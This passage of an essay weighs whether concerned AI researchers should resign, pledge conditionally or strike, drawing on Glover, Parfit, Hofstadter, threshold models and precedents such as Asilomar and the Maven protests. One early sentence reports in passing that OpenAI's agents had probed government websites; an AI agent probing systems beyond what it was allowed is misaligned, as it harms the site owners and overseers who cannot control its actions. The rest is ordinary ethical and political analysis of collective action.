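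Coxon was also lucky in his timing. Lichtenberg points out that Americans had turned against data centres in February and March. By September, 64% opposed building them rapidly and 77% were worried about electricity prices, so many people were ready to think badly of AI companies. The summer's attacks had made the danger easier to imagine, and the July letter had shown that concern was widespread among staff. Sharma had given a similar warning just as opinion was turning, before the attacks, and attention to it had faded quickly.

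Still, the incidents and the letter alone had not produced this kind of political response. Coxon supplied a simple story about a person who had given something up, and his colleagues confirmed it. If he had stayed, something else might well have started the same argument a few weeks later, perhaps the news that OpenAI's agents had probed government websites. In that case, his leaving mainly made the argument happen sooner and made it about extinction rather than computer security. That would still be a large effect for one person, and far larger than anything Anthropic lost when a researcher left after four months.

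Another researcher should not expect the response Coxon got. Lichtenberg counts at least five prominent resignations or mass statements over AI safety since 2023, and only Coxon's drew a response this large. For someone deciding whether to resign as a warning, what happened to Leike and Sharma is a better guide, unless that person has something new to reveal or knows that senior colleagues will back them in public.

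## When many people reason alike

A researcher who looks at what Leike and Sharma achieved by resigning may decide that one more resignation would change little. Hundreds of people at the frontier companies have similar worries and can draw the same conclusion. If they all do, they will all stay and never find out what leaving together could have achieved. So perhaps a researcher should ask what would happen if everyone in a similar position followed the same rule, as well as what their own resignation would do. The questions can have different answers, and philosophers disagree about which should settle the choice.

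### Beans, buttons and small chances

*It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, a 1975 paper by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, examines excuses of this kind, including the excuse that a person's contribution is too small to matter. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village at lunchtime and each take a bowl of a hundred beans from one of a hundred villagers. A week later they return with moral doubts. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so this time each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers lose their whole lunch again, but the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013).

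Glover concludes that when harm comes in degrees, an act too small to notice still counts for its fraction of the harm. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains that each bandit's share in his example is a hundred beans, or one whole lunch. Voting is different because it has a sharp threshold, so a vote that doesn't change the winner contributes no fraction of the victory.

Research that speeds up AI is mostly like the beans. If a thousand people bring a dangerous system forward by a year, each brings it forward by about nine hours, which nobody would notice. A company's decision to release a model is more like an election, since one more objection either changes the decision or has no effect.

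In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each press a button that makes the pain of each of a thousand victims imperceptibly worse. Together they cause agony, and Parfit thinks each acts as wrongly as if he had tortured one victim by himself. He also thinks it is a mistake to ignore tiny chances when the stakes are enormous. A nuclear engineer might reasonably disregard a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but not the same chance of killing a million. If a researcher's work raises the chance of human extinction by one in a million, the expected toll is about 8,000 deaths among the 8 billion people alive.

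The same calculation applies to someone whose safety research lowers the chance by one in a million. It therefore can't settle whether a researcher should leave, but it rules out "my part is too small to matter" as a reason not to think about the question.

Parfit also warns against dividing up the credit. Suppose it takes four people to rescue a hundred trapped miners, and four have already volunteered. A fifth could join them and claim a share of twenty lives, or go elsewhere and save ten people alone. The fifth should go elsewhere, because the miners will live anyway. If only three have volunteered, a fourth person's share would be twenty-five lives, but they should join even if they could save fifty people elsewhere, because the rescue would fail without them. Likewise, a member of a twenty-person safety team should not claim a twentieth of what it achieves, because they may add almost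 nothing, or the whole project may depend on them.

### When others would do it anyway

Glover's main example is a scientist who develops chemical and biological weapons and says, correctly, that someone else would otherwise do it. The older chemist made the same argument to George. It is harder to answer than the bandits' excuse, because if an equally able replacement takes the job, refusing it prevents none of the harm.

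People often reply by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, thinks this question doesn't help. "The same" could fairly be described as taking such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, and nothing would get worse if everyone did that. Ignoring what other people will do is no better. A country might disarm because it would be best if every country did, and its enemies might then destroy it.

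But Lyons's description can be misleading when many people rely on it. If a company can't replace everyone at once, "someone else would do it" may be true of any one researcher but not of the whole group.

Glover himself relies more on side effects. A scientist who openly refuses makes the work a little less respectable and is free to do something more useful. Glover also considers someone who takes the job and works as slowly as possible without getting fired, much as Schindler ran his factories in MacAskill's example. He suspects such a person would find it hard to keep the dishonesty out of the rest of their life. But he admits side effects don't always count against the job, for instance if the scientist is obscure, has a large family to support and is unlikely to find other work.

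In Parfit's version of the problem, two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman makes the victim worse off, given what the other does. In 1984, Parfit argued that each still acts wrongly because together they cause the death. He made an exception for someone who acts only because the harm is already certain. Suppose X has given a man a fatal poison, and Y can save another person's life in a way that kills the man a few minutes before the poison would. Parfit holds X alone responsible, because the man would have lived if X had acted differently.

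A researcher who stays to make AI safer might claim to be in Y's position. The claim is plausible if people who don't care about the danger would build the technology regardless. But if most of the staff stay only because they expect everyone else to, then nobody is in X's position, and the staff could have prevented the harm together.

Four years later, in a rough draft called *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew his claim that we sometimes have to appeal to what a group does. He now thought each person should do whatever has the best expected results, given the evidence about what others will do. If trying for the better outcome requires no sacrifice, even the slightest chance that enough others will try is sufficient reason to try. Otherwise, each person has to predict what the others will do. Resigning usually means giving up influence as well as money, so on Parfit's later view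 a researcher has to predict what colleagues will do, while they may be trying to predict what the researcher will do.

### Hofstadter's letter

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1983) proposed a solution in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*. He wrote to 20 friends and offered them a prisoner's dilemma for real money. Each friend chose once whether to cooperate or defect, without talking to the others, and that choice applied in a pairing with each of the other 19. Two cooperators would get $3 each, and two defectors $1 each. If one defected and the other cooperated, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Everyone would earn $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected.

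Hofstadter reasoned that all 20 faced the same problem, so if logic led one of them to an answer, it would lead the others to the same one. The only possible results were then $57 each if everyone cooperated or $19 each if everyone defected, so he concluded that everyone should cooperate. He called this superrationality. The forum post *Hofstadter's Superrationality* quotes him insisting that the argument assumes only that rational people reason alike and is "not an endorsement of any mystical kind of causality".

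Fourteen of Hofstadter's 20 friends defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. They were intelligent people who had received identical letters, and they still didn't reason alike. AI researchers have different jobs, families and estimates of the danger, so they are even less likely to do so.

Superrational people don't all have to do the same thing. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, a trillionaire offers a billion dollars to one of 20 people, but only if exactly one of them replies. The best rule they can share is to each reply with a probability of one in 20, which produces exactly one reply about 38% of the time.

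Concerned staff may need a rule like this. Suppose a company has 30 of them, ten are enough to install the low-effort safeguards that Shlegeris describes, and the other 20 would do more good elsewhere. If each independently leaves with a probability of two thirds, ten will stay on average, but fewer than ten will stay in about 43% of cases. Talking to each other about who should stay would work much better.

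### Three ways to treat a correlated choice

Whether superrationality makes sense depends on how we think about a choice linked to someone else's. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) uses the example of a prisoner's dilemma against an exact psychological twin. The twin will almost certainly make the same choice, although neither player's choice can affect the other's.

Someone who follows causal decision theory considers only what their act causes. They can't affect the twin's choice, and defecting is better for them whatever the twin does, so they defect. Someone who follows evidential decision theory also treats their act as evidence of what the twin does. If they cooperate, they should expect the twin to have cooperated as well, so they cooperate.

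Followers of functional decision theory treat the choice as the output of a way of reasoning. They choose the output that would be best if everyone who reasons that way produced it, so they also cooperate with the twin. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that this treats the twin's policy as a logical consequence of one's own. A full account would need something like a formal theory of logical causality.

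Evidential and functional decision theory can disagree when something other than shared reasoning links people's choices. If low morale is making people resign across the industry, one person's urge to leave is evidence that others will leave too. An evidential decision theorist may count that in favour of leaving, unless they already know about the morale problem. A functional decision theorist won't count it, because the others' decisions wouldn't come from the same reasoning as their own.

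Real colleagues don't reason exactly alike. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers two players whose choices match 80% of the time. In the earlier game between two developers, stopping together was worth 3 to each, continuing together 2, continuing alone 4 and stopping alone 1. If we treat those numbers as amounts and assume the same 80% match, the expected value of stopping is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1, or 2.6, and that of continuing is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4, or 2.4. Stopping is better as long as the choices match more than 75% of the time.

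### When one in 500 is enough

A joint departure could be worth so much that a far weaker link would be enough. Suppose that a researcher's own departure costs the world 1 unit, perhaps because the company loses a careful employee, and that a joint departure by many others gains 500:

| | Others leave together | Others stay |
|---|---|---|
| **Researcher leaves** | 499 | −1 |
| **Researcher stays** | 500 | 0 |

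Let p be the chance that the others leave if the researcher leaves, and q the chance that they do if the researcher stays. Leaving is worth 500p − 1 and staying is worth 500q, so leaving is better when

p − q > 1/500.

For example, if the researcher thinks the chance of a joint departure is 1.5% if they leave and 1% if they stay, leaving is worth 6.5 and staying is worth 5.

A causal decision theorist accepts this calculation if the extra half a percentage point comes from influence, such as colleagues following the researcher's example. They reject it if the researcher's choice is only evidence of what the others will do, because the colleagues will then act the same way whether or not the researcher leaves, and leaving makes the result 1 unit worse in either column. On this view, resigning to get good news about one's colleagues is like pushing a barometer's needle towards "fair" to improve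 the weather. A functional decision theorist would reply that the comparison fails because the researcher and the colleagues may be working through the same argument, while the needle and the weather don't reason at all.

Carlsmith left this question open when he joined Anthropic, but one of the company's capabilities researchers answered it on LessWrong in 2025. The researcher thought their work was probably good on balance because it gave Anthropic more influence, though they counted faster AI development as a downside. They said they would probably quit "for decision theory reasons" if large fractions of staff at other companies felt similarly. But the researcher thought no significant group elsewhere was using anything like their decision process, and compared the situation to playing against "defect-bot", a program that always defects.

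The staff letter of July 2026 was evidence that many people elsewhere felt similarly, but little evidence that they would reason alike about resigning. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks also had similar fears and worked at the same company, but only Coxon left.

If a researcher's choice is linked to other people's, the sum also understates the damage when too few of them leave. Suppose 50 colleagues will do whatever the researcher does. If 51 departures are enough, the world gains 500 units in all, and if they aren't, it loses 51. Leaving then makes sense only if the chance that 51 departures are enough is above 51/551, or about 9%, instead of one in 500.

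That risk is serious because people who find this reasoning persuasive are unevenly spread across the industry. If they are mostly careful people at careful companies, a rule that they should all leave will remove the staff most worth keeping and hardly affect the most reckless company. The Anthropic researcher was therefore right to ask about people elsewhere.

### "Better me than someone else" as a rule

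The same test applies to people who join or stay. If everyone who thinks "better me than someone else" takes a job, the field gains a large and skilled workforce. In the earlier elasticity example, each person who joins adds a quarter of a worker on net, so 400 people who join for this reason add about 100 workers, even though each expects mainly to displace somebody. The larger supply of applicants also lets companies choose the best of them and pay slightly less.

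A researcher can reject superrationality and still care about this result. The quarter of a worker is an ordinary causal effect that the argument "someone else would do it" leaves out. Careers advisers and well-known researchers have even more reason to think about the rule, because hundreds of people may follow their advice or example.

People could follow a narrower rule that works better, taking a safety job only if the company would otherwise fill it badly or leave it empty. Parfit imagines people pouring pints of water into a cart for thirsty men in the desert. Once the cart is full, another pint only makes it overflow, so nobody has a reason to add one. Similarly, if everyone followed the narrower rule, they would stop joining once good candidates had filled the useful posts. "Better me than someone else" has no such stopping point in capabilities research, where a stronger candidate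 usually speeds up progress.

### When the most optimistic person decides

People who reason alike can still make different mistakes. If several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, and each acts on their own estimate of its value, the action will happen more often than it should, because it takes only one person who overestimates the benefits. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

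Suppose that joining a company is really worth −1 to the world. Twenty people estimate its value independently, with errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Any one of them has about a 16% chance of wrongly finding it positive. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.841²⁰ ≈ 97%.

On average, about three of the 20 will join, and they will be the ones who erred most in the company's favour. A company's staff may therefore think too well of it even before the job can affect their judgement.

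The curse is worse for founding a company than for taking a job, because a mistaken group of founders can add a whole competitor to the race, while the harm from a mistaken recruit is limited to one person's work. Even if starting a safety-focused AI company is a bad idea, the most optimistic of 20 groups considering it may go ahead.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence before acting, or defer to what most of the group thinks. If the 20 average their estimates, the chance that the average is positive falls to about four in a million. Someone who can't consult the others can set a higher bar for acting to allow for the selection. If each person acts only when they estimate the benefit at more than about 1.4, the chance that anyone acts wrongly falls from 97% to about 16%, the same as if one person were deciding alone.

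These corrections also apply to drastic public exits. One person can resign with a sweeping accusation, or reveal confidential research in doing so, and the other staff can't undo it. If Lambert is right that extreme warnings polarise opinion, everyone who works on AI safety shares the harm. A researcher who is the only one of 20 informed colleagues in favour of such an exit should consider that the other 19 may have noticed a good reason against it.

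People can still give good warnings under a higher bar. If a warning is worth +1, each of the 20 has about a 35% chance of estimating its value above 1.4, so it is almost certain that at least one of them will speak. Requiring unanimity would be far worse, because there would be a 97% chance that at least one person would mistakenly think the warning harmful and block it. The 2016 paper also describes this reversed form of the curse.

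The figures hold only if people's errors are independent. Colleagues who own the same shares and hear the same arguments tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging their views won't remove those. Someone deciding whether to join or leave should therefore also consult people who turned down a similar job and people who quit one. Asking current colleagues is still useful because it can reveal how many of them would leave too.

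## Refusing together: thresholds, conditional pledges and moratoria

Colleagues who discuss leaving may find that many of them would go if enough others did. Even so, they could all stay because each is waiting for someone else to go first.

### A crowd of 100

The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled groups like this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person joins in. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0 and will break a window unprompted. Another has a threshold of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person's act brings in the second, those two bring in the third, and eventually all 100 riot.

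If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window. But everyone else is waiting for at least two others to riot, so the riot ends with a single rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would describe the original crowd as a mob of radicals and the new one as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

In general, if a share r(t) of the group has joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are x or lower, then

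r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the crowd stops growing when F(r) = r. Kuran's ten protesters followed the same rule. A lone resignation therefore tells us little about how many colleagues nearly followed. Granovetter also applied the model to strikes, and expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it, because it is dangerous for people with insecure jobs to be among the first few strikers. AI researchers on work visas are in much the same position.

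A group can be very willing to act and still do nothing. If all 100 people have a threshold of 1, nobody starts, although they are far keener on average than Granovetter's rioters. But real people don't apply their thresholds so exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each person a probability of acting,

1/(1 + e^(m(T − L))),

where T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage of the group already acting, and a lower m means more randomness. With m at 0.2, someone who is waiting for two people has a 45% chance of acting when only one has. In the stalled crowd, somebody will probably join early and restart the process. Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness of this kind removed most of the fragility. This is more reassuring for petitions than for resignations, since people sign things on impulse much more readily than they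 give up a salary. People in the model can also change their minds, which is hard to do after resigning.

### How a conditional pledge works

With a conditional pledge, nobody has to go first. Suppose we ask everyone in the stalled crowd to promise to act if at least 50 people make the same promise. Anyone with a threshold of 49 or lower can safely sign, because they will have to act only if at least 49 others do too. Exactly 50 people have thresholds that low, so the pledge takes effect. Once those 50 act, the person with a threshold of 50 joins, and the rest follow.

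*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted online in 2026, adapts this idea to AI companies. It would work like this:

1. Organisers survey staff to find out whether enough of them would sign some version of the pledge, and what puts off the others.
2. They settle on a number of people, N, and a number of months, K. Each signer promises to stop capabilities research for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier company sign.
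3. A secure website checks where each signer works and keeps the names secret. It publishes a running count for each company, labelled only "Org. A", "Org. B" and so on.
4. If every company reaches N, the website publishes the names and the signers stop.

They could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The proposal lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

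The survey matters because organisers can easily choose the wrong N. Imagine that it produces these answers at one company:

| Signatures needed (N) | Staff who would sign on those terms |
|---|---|
| 20 | 10 |
| 100 | 130 |
| 300 | 250 |

Only the middle threshold works. With a threshold of 20, most people think the group is too small to protect them, and with 300, there aren't enough willing people. Organisers who guessed 20 or 300 would wrongly conclude that the staff did not want to act.

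Requiring N signatures at every company makes success much less likely. If each company has an independent 80% chance of reaching N, the chance that all seven do is 21%. Without the two Chinese companies, it is 33%.

### Trust, secrecy and keeping the promise

Signers have to trust the count. If false signatures pushed the total past N, the website would publish the names of real employees even though too few of their colleagues had signed. An employer could even do this deliberately. But verifying where signers work is also risky, since a message to a work email address may alert the company. The proposal offers no risk-free way to verify employment. A law firm or union that inspected payslips in person would be slower but would leave less evidence.

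Keeping names secret protects the early signers, whom a company could otherwise dismiss one by one. The running count still has to be public so that people can prepare. According to the proposal, even a pledge that never took effect would either show how many researchers were willing to make a sacrifice or weaken the case for letting the industry regulate itself. But a public count that stayed low might also show executives that they had little to fear.

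Once a pledge reaches its threshold, the signers still have to keep their word. The Free State Project, a libertarian campaign, asked people to pledge to move to New Hampshire once 20,000 had signed. It reached that number in 2016, but only about 6,000 had moved by 2022. Moving house is probably harder than taking three months' leave, but the signers faced no penalty for changing their minds. A researcher who wants at least 200 colleagues to walk out, and expects 70% of signers to do so, needs a threshold of about 286.

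Publishing the names helps hold signers to the pledge, because a signer who stays at work has already annoyed the employer and now also looks unreliable to colleagues. Signers could also each put down a deposit that they lose if they break the pledge, as the smokers in the Philippines did. If the situation is a stag hunt, where each signer wants to stop as long as the others do, they may need no penalty.

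### What AI staff have done together

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday in November 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The directors were at first prepared to test whether the staff meant it, but within days Altman was back and most of the board had gone.

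Signing was fairly safe, because Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone who wanted to follow Altman. It was also in the employees' financial interest. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, reported that investors had been about to buy staff shares at an $86 billion valuation, and that the sale was almost certain to fall through without Altman. Shontell also understood that one investment firm had helped to draft the letter. The threat may have been partly a bluff, since staff had little enthusiasm for working at Microsoft, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023).

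The episode shows that a frontier company can't withstand losing nearly all its staff at once. It is much weaker evidence about a walkout over safety, which would probably lower the value of the strikers' shares and turn the company's investors against them. OpenAI's staff were also threatening to carry on the same work elsewhere.

Google's staff did act against their company's commercial interests in 2018, when more than 4,600 of them signed the petition against Project Maven, according to Firstpost's *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven*. Google let the 18-month contract lapse in March 2019, though it did not rule out other military AI work, The Intercept (2018) reported.

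The protest kept Google out of Maven for years, but Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over the work. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, puts the ceiling of Palantir's Maven contract above $1 billion by May 2025. The US military used the resulting software to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war in Iran.

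Similar protests failed in 2026. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI then signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to refuse the same uses, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies later agreed to let the military use their models for any lawful purpose.

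About 1,000 people signed another letter against Google's deal, and Google told staff it was proud to work with the military. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gives several reasons why staff had lost power since 2018. Layoffs had weakened their position, and Google had shut many of the internal mailing lists they used to organise. Google could also point out that its rivals had accepted similar terms. This last reason is a strong argument for organising across companies, but the "We Will Not Be Divided" letter had signatories from more than one company and still failed. They had not committed to do anything if the companies refused.

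Some Google DeepMind staff have since considered going further. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that employees in Britain began a bid in May 2026 to form what would be the first union at a frontier AI company. CXM's *The AI Backlash Arrives* reports that 98% voted in favour, and mentions possible "research strikes", in which staff would stop improving the company's core AI products. They objected to military contracts, but people worried about extinction could use the same method. A union would also solve some of the pledge's practical problems, because unions already know how to verify membership, run a trusted ballot and pay strikers.

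### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

The signers of the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause, and that the signers disagree among themselves. No signer promised to resign, strike or refuse any task, whatever the government did.

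akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. By early August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026). Mowshowitz's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* includes an early estimate of how much of each company had signed:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Approximate staff, from LinkedIn | Signatures |
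|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,600 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,500 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,200 | 199 |

Senior researchers signed at higher rates than these averages. But xAI was missing from the signatories, so a pledge that needed signatures from every frontier company would have failed.

Mowshowitz thinks the modest request was the right choice, because people could support it whether or not they thought a slowdown was needed yet. Neel Nanda, who had doubted in 2025 that even 50 employees would publicly support a halt, signed this milder text. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it, so most signers had little reason to fear their employer. Almost a quarter of them still withheld their names. Presumably far fewer people would sign a promise to stop work, especially if their names might become public.

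### When scientists stopped

Biologists have gone further than AI researchers and stopped some of their work. In the early 1970s, they learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some feared that the new combinations might turn harmless gut bacteria into dangerous ones. In April 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to decide what to do. Berg recalled that one of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do the experiments (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

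That July, the group asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause tumours, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume work under strict rules, though the dangers later turned out to be minimal.

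Several things made this easier. Few people had mastered the technique, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. Cheating was also pointless for scientists who wanted credit, because they would have had to publish the experiment and reveal that they had broken the rules.

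The pause was also short, which mattered because the long-run rewards were large. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who developed the basic method of gene-splicing, both signed the call for a pause. The patent on their technique later earned about $255 million, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists came together to set biosafety standards at Asilomar* (2025). Delaying some risky experiments for seven months did not cost them that money. Researchers became less careful when a delay could mean losing a prize. In 1977, a team racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and had to destroy the results and start again.

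A newer case, mirror life, inspired the AI pledge proposal. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left- or right-handed forms, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, so immune systems might fail to recognise it. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that nobody should create such an organism without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and asked funders not to support attempts. Some of them had worked towards mirror cells. But the group thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so nobody has yet had to give up an organism they could make.

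These are the conditions that helped, beside the position of frontier AI:

| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Mirror life | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few laboratories | Yes | Yes | Few companies, but thousands of staff |
| Common funders | Yes | Largely, through public and charitable grants | No, rival companies with their own investors |
| Visible violations | Yes, because researchers publish | Probably, because the work would take many specialists | Mostly no, because companies train models in private |
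| Short term | Seven months | No end date | Possible, if the pledge sets one |
| Small rewards for defecting | Yes, during the pause | Yes, so far | No |

The restraint on creating mirror life has no end date, so a short time limit may matter only when people are giving up something valuable. One person working in secret can be enough to defeat collective restraint. In 2015, an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies with gene-edited embryos before safety questions were resolved. Three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had done so, after working largely in secret.

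Frontier AI meets the first condition in part and could meet the fourth. Governments could supply something like the second by making public contracts or access to computing power depend on compliance, and independent evaluators working inside the companies could make violations easier to detect. The rewards are much harder to change. A biologist who waited seven months could expect the same discoveries to still be there, but an AI company may lose customers and investors to a rival within weeks.

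### The obstacles, and some replies

Rivals in other countries might carry on, and Chinese researchers who joined a pledge could face consequences worse than losing a job. A commenter on the proposal estimated that developers they considered untrustworthy, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would need their staff to join too. A six-week strike might not need them, but it would use up some of the leaders' advantage, though rivals who train on the leaders' models would also have less to copy.

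Antitrust law is a problem mainly for companies. Benton warns that companies that agreed to restrain themselves would currently risk liability, because US law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. Workers have more freedom, since the law generally exempts employees who jointly withhold their labour to protect their own interests. No court seems to have decided whether fear of extinction counts as such an interest. The exemption would also be harder to claim if chief executives signed the pledge or quietly encouraged it, because the strike would look like an agreement among companies.

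US labour law gives strikers limited protection. Employers can usually replace them permanently, and the law generally does not protect people who come to work but refuse part of their work. The proposal's gentlest option, doing only safety research for a few months, may therefore be legally riskier than walking out. Supervisors have hardly any protection, although the people who lead research teams are among the hardest to replace.

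Some people also risk far more than others. An engineer on an H-1B visa, a common US work visa, has 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. Wealthier colleagues could pay into a strike fund. Paying 300 people $30,000 a month for three months would cost $27 million, which a group that includes some very rich people could afford. The fund wouldn't protect anyone's visa, but people with secure immigration status could agree to refuse first.

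A walkout would also affect some companies more than others. If the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" had all walked out, Anthropic would have lost about five times as large a share of its staff as Google DeepMind. Requiring 100 strikers at each company would narrow this gap but not close it, since 100 people are 1.8% of Anthropic's staff and about 1% of each of the others'. A fairer pledge would require the same percentage at every company.

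The most serious obstacle is that the work might continue without the strikers. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even if AI agents didn't take over the strikers' work, a strike might cause little delay. By the rough estimate described earlier, the field would have to shrink fifteenfold to halve its pace. By the same estimate, if a random 4% of staff, about the share that signed the July letter, stopped work for three months, they would delay progress by roughly one day, and if half of all staff did so, the delay would be about two weeks.

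The reply is that strikers would not be a random sample. If they included most of the hundred or so people at each company who are hard to replace, the delay could be much longer. Writing code is also only part of the work, since someone still has to decide what the agents should do. But this argument gets weaker as the agents improve, and the person who proposed the pledge agrees that researchers may be running out of time to have a major effect.

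A strike could still matter politically, as Coxon's resignation did, or as a threat that staff never have to carry out. OpenAI's board and Google's executives both gave in to demands they could meet with a single decision. A demand to run a promised test before releasing a model is of that kind, unlike a demand to stop until the world is ready. It also avoids most of the other obstacles, since it doesn't require China's signature or an agreement between companies. The delay might be only a few weeks, and staff would know whether the company had complied. Fifty people who were essential to a launch could make a conditional pledge to stop working on it until the test was done. They might lose their jobs, but dismissing all of them would probably delay the launch longer than the test would.

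## Political actors who stay engaged: how far the comparison holds

People who give up on politics often hear that they are leaving it to those who care less. Suppose 40 of 100 voters want stricter pollution laws and the other 60 don't. If 20 of the 40 stop voting in disgust, their side's share of the vote falls from 40% to 25%, and everyone still has to breathe the air. By the same reasoning, concerned researchers should not abandon AI, because companies will go on building it and the researchers will live with the result either way. Benton's fear about who replaces safety researchers rests on similar reasoning.

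Parties boycott elections, officials resign from governments, and legislators walk out to stop a vote. Whether abstaining in these ways achieves anything depends a lot on the institution's rules.

### A council of nine

Suppose four of the nine members of a town council are reformers, and the other five usually vote against them. The reformers lose 5–4 if everyone attends and 5–0 if they stay at home. Their absence doesn't change the result, but it loses them the chance to persuade one of the five, which is all they need to win. Doing that one time in ten would win them about two votes in every 20.

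Now suppose the council can't meet without six members. The reformers can stop all business, including business they support, by staying away. All four have to stay away, because the council can meet again as soon as one returns.

Research does not closely resemble either case. Suppose the nine are digging a tunnel, and four of them think it may collapse on the town. If those four leave, the others dig at five ninths of the original speed. If the town then hires three replacements, in line with the earlier elasticity example, the speed rises to eight ninths. But if one of the four was the only person who knew how to prop up the roof, the work may stop or continue with a weaker roof.

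| What the nine do | All nine take part | The four stay away |
|---|---|---|
| Vote by majority | Reformers lose 5–4 unless they persuade someone | Reformers lose 5–0 |
| Vote with a quorum of six | Same as above | No business until one of the four returns |
| Dig a tunnel | Full speed | 56% of full speed, or 89% with three replacements |

### Election boycotts

A party that boycotts an election is usually in the same position as the reformers under majority rule, because the vote goes ahead without it. In *Threaten but Participate* (Brookings Institution, 2010), Matthew Frankel examined 171 threatened and actual boycotts of national elections between 1990 and 2009. Only about 4% turned out well for the boycotters.

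Election boycotts could fail badly. Iraq's main Sunni groups boycotted the January 2005 election, and Sunni parties won five of the 275 seats, which left them little say in drafting the new constitution. They took part that December and won 55 seats. In Venezuela, four opposition parties that held 41 seats boycotted the 2005 election, and Hugo Chávez's side won every seat. Frankel thinks this gave Chávez the backing to strengthen his powers and remove presidential term limits.

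Some of the successful boycotts had mass protest behind them. In Bangladesh in 1996, the opposition combined its boycott with general strikes that practically shut the country down. The government won nearly every seat, but the strikes continued until it agreed to a new election, which the opposition won. The other successes came in parliaments that needed a quorum to choose a president.

Threats worked much better than boycotts. Before South Africa's first election after apartheid, in 1994, the Zulu leader Mangosuthu Buthelezi threatened to keep his party out. He won a change to the ballot and more autonomy for his region, and then took part. In Cambodia in 1998, four parties threatened a boycott, and the government, which wanted foreign lenders to resume their loans, let an ousted rival stand. Both governments needed outsiders to accept the election as fair. An AI company that relies on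 its reputation for safety has a similar weakness, particularly if it is about to sell shares to the public. Safety staff have less leverage over a company that never claimed to be careful. If people always followed Frankel's advice to threaten and then participate, governments would eventually ignore the threats.

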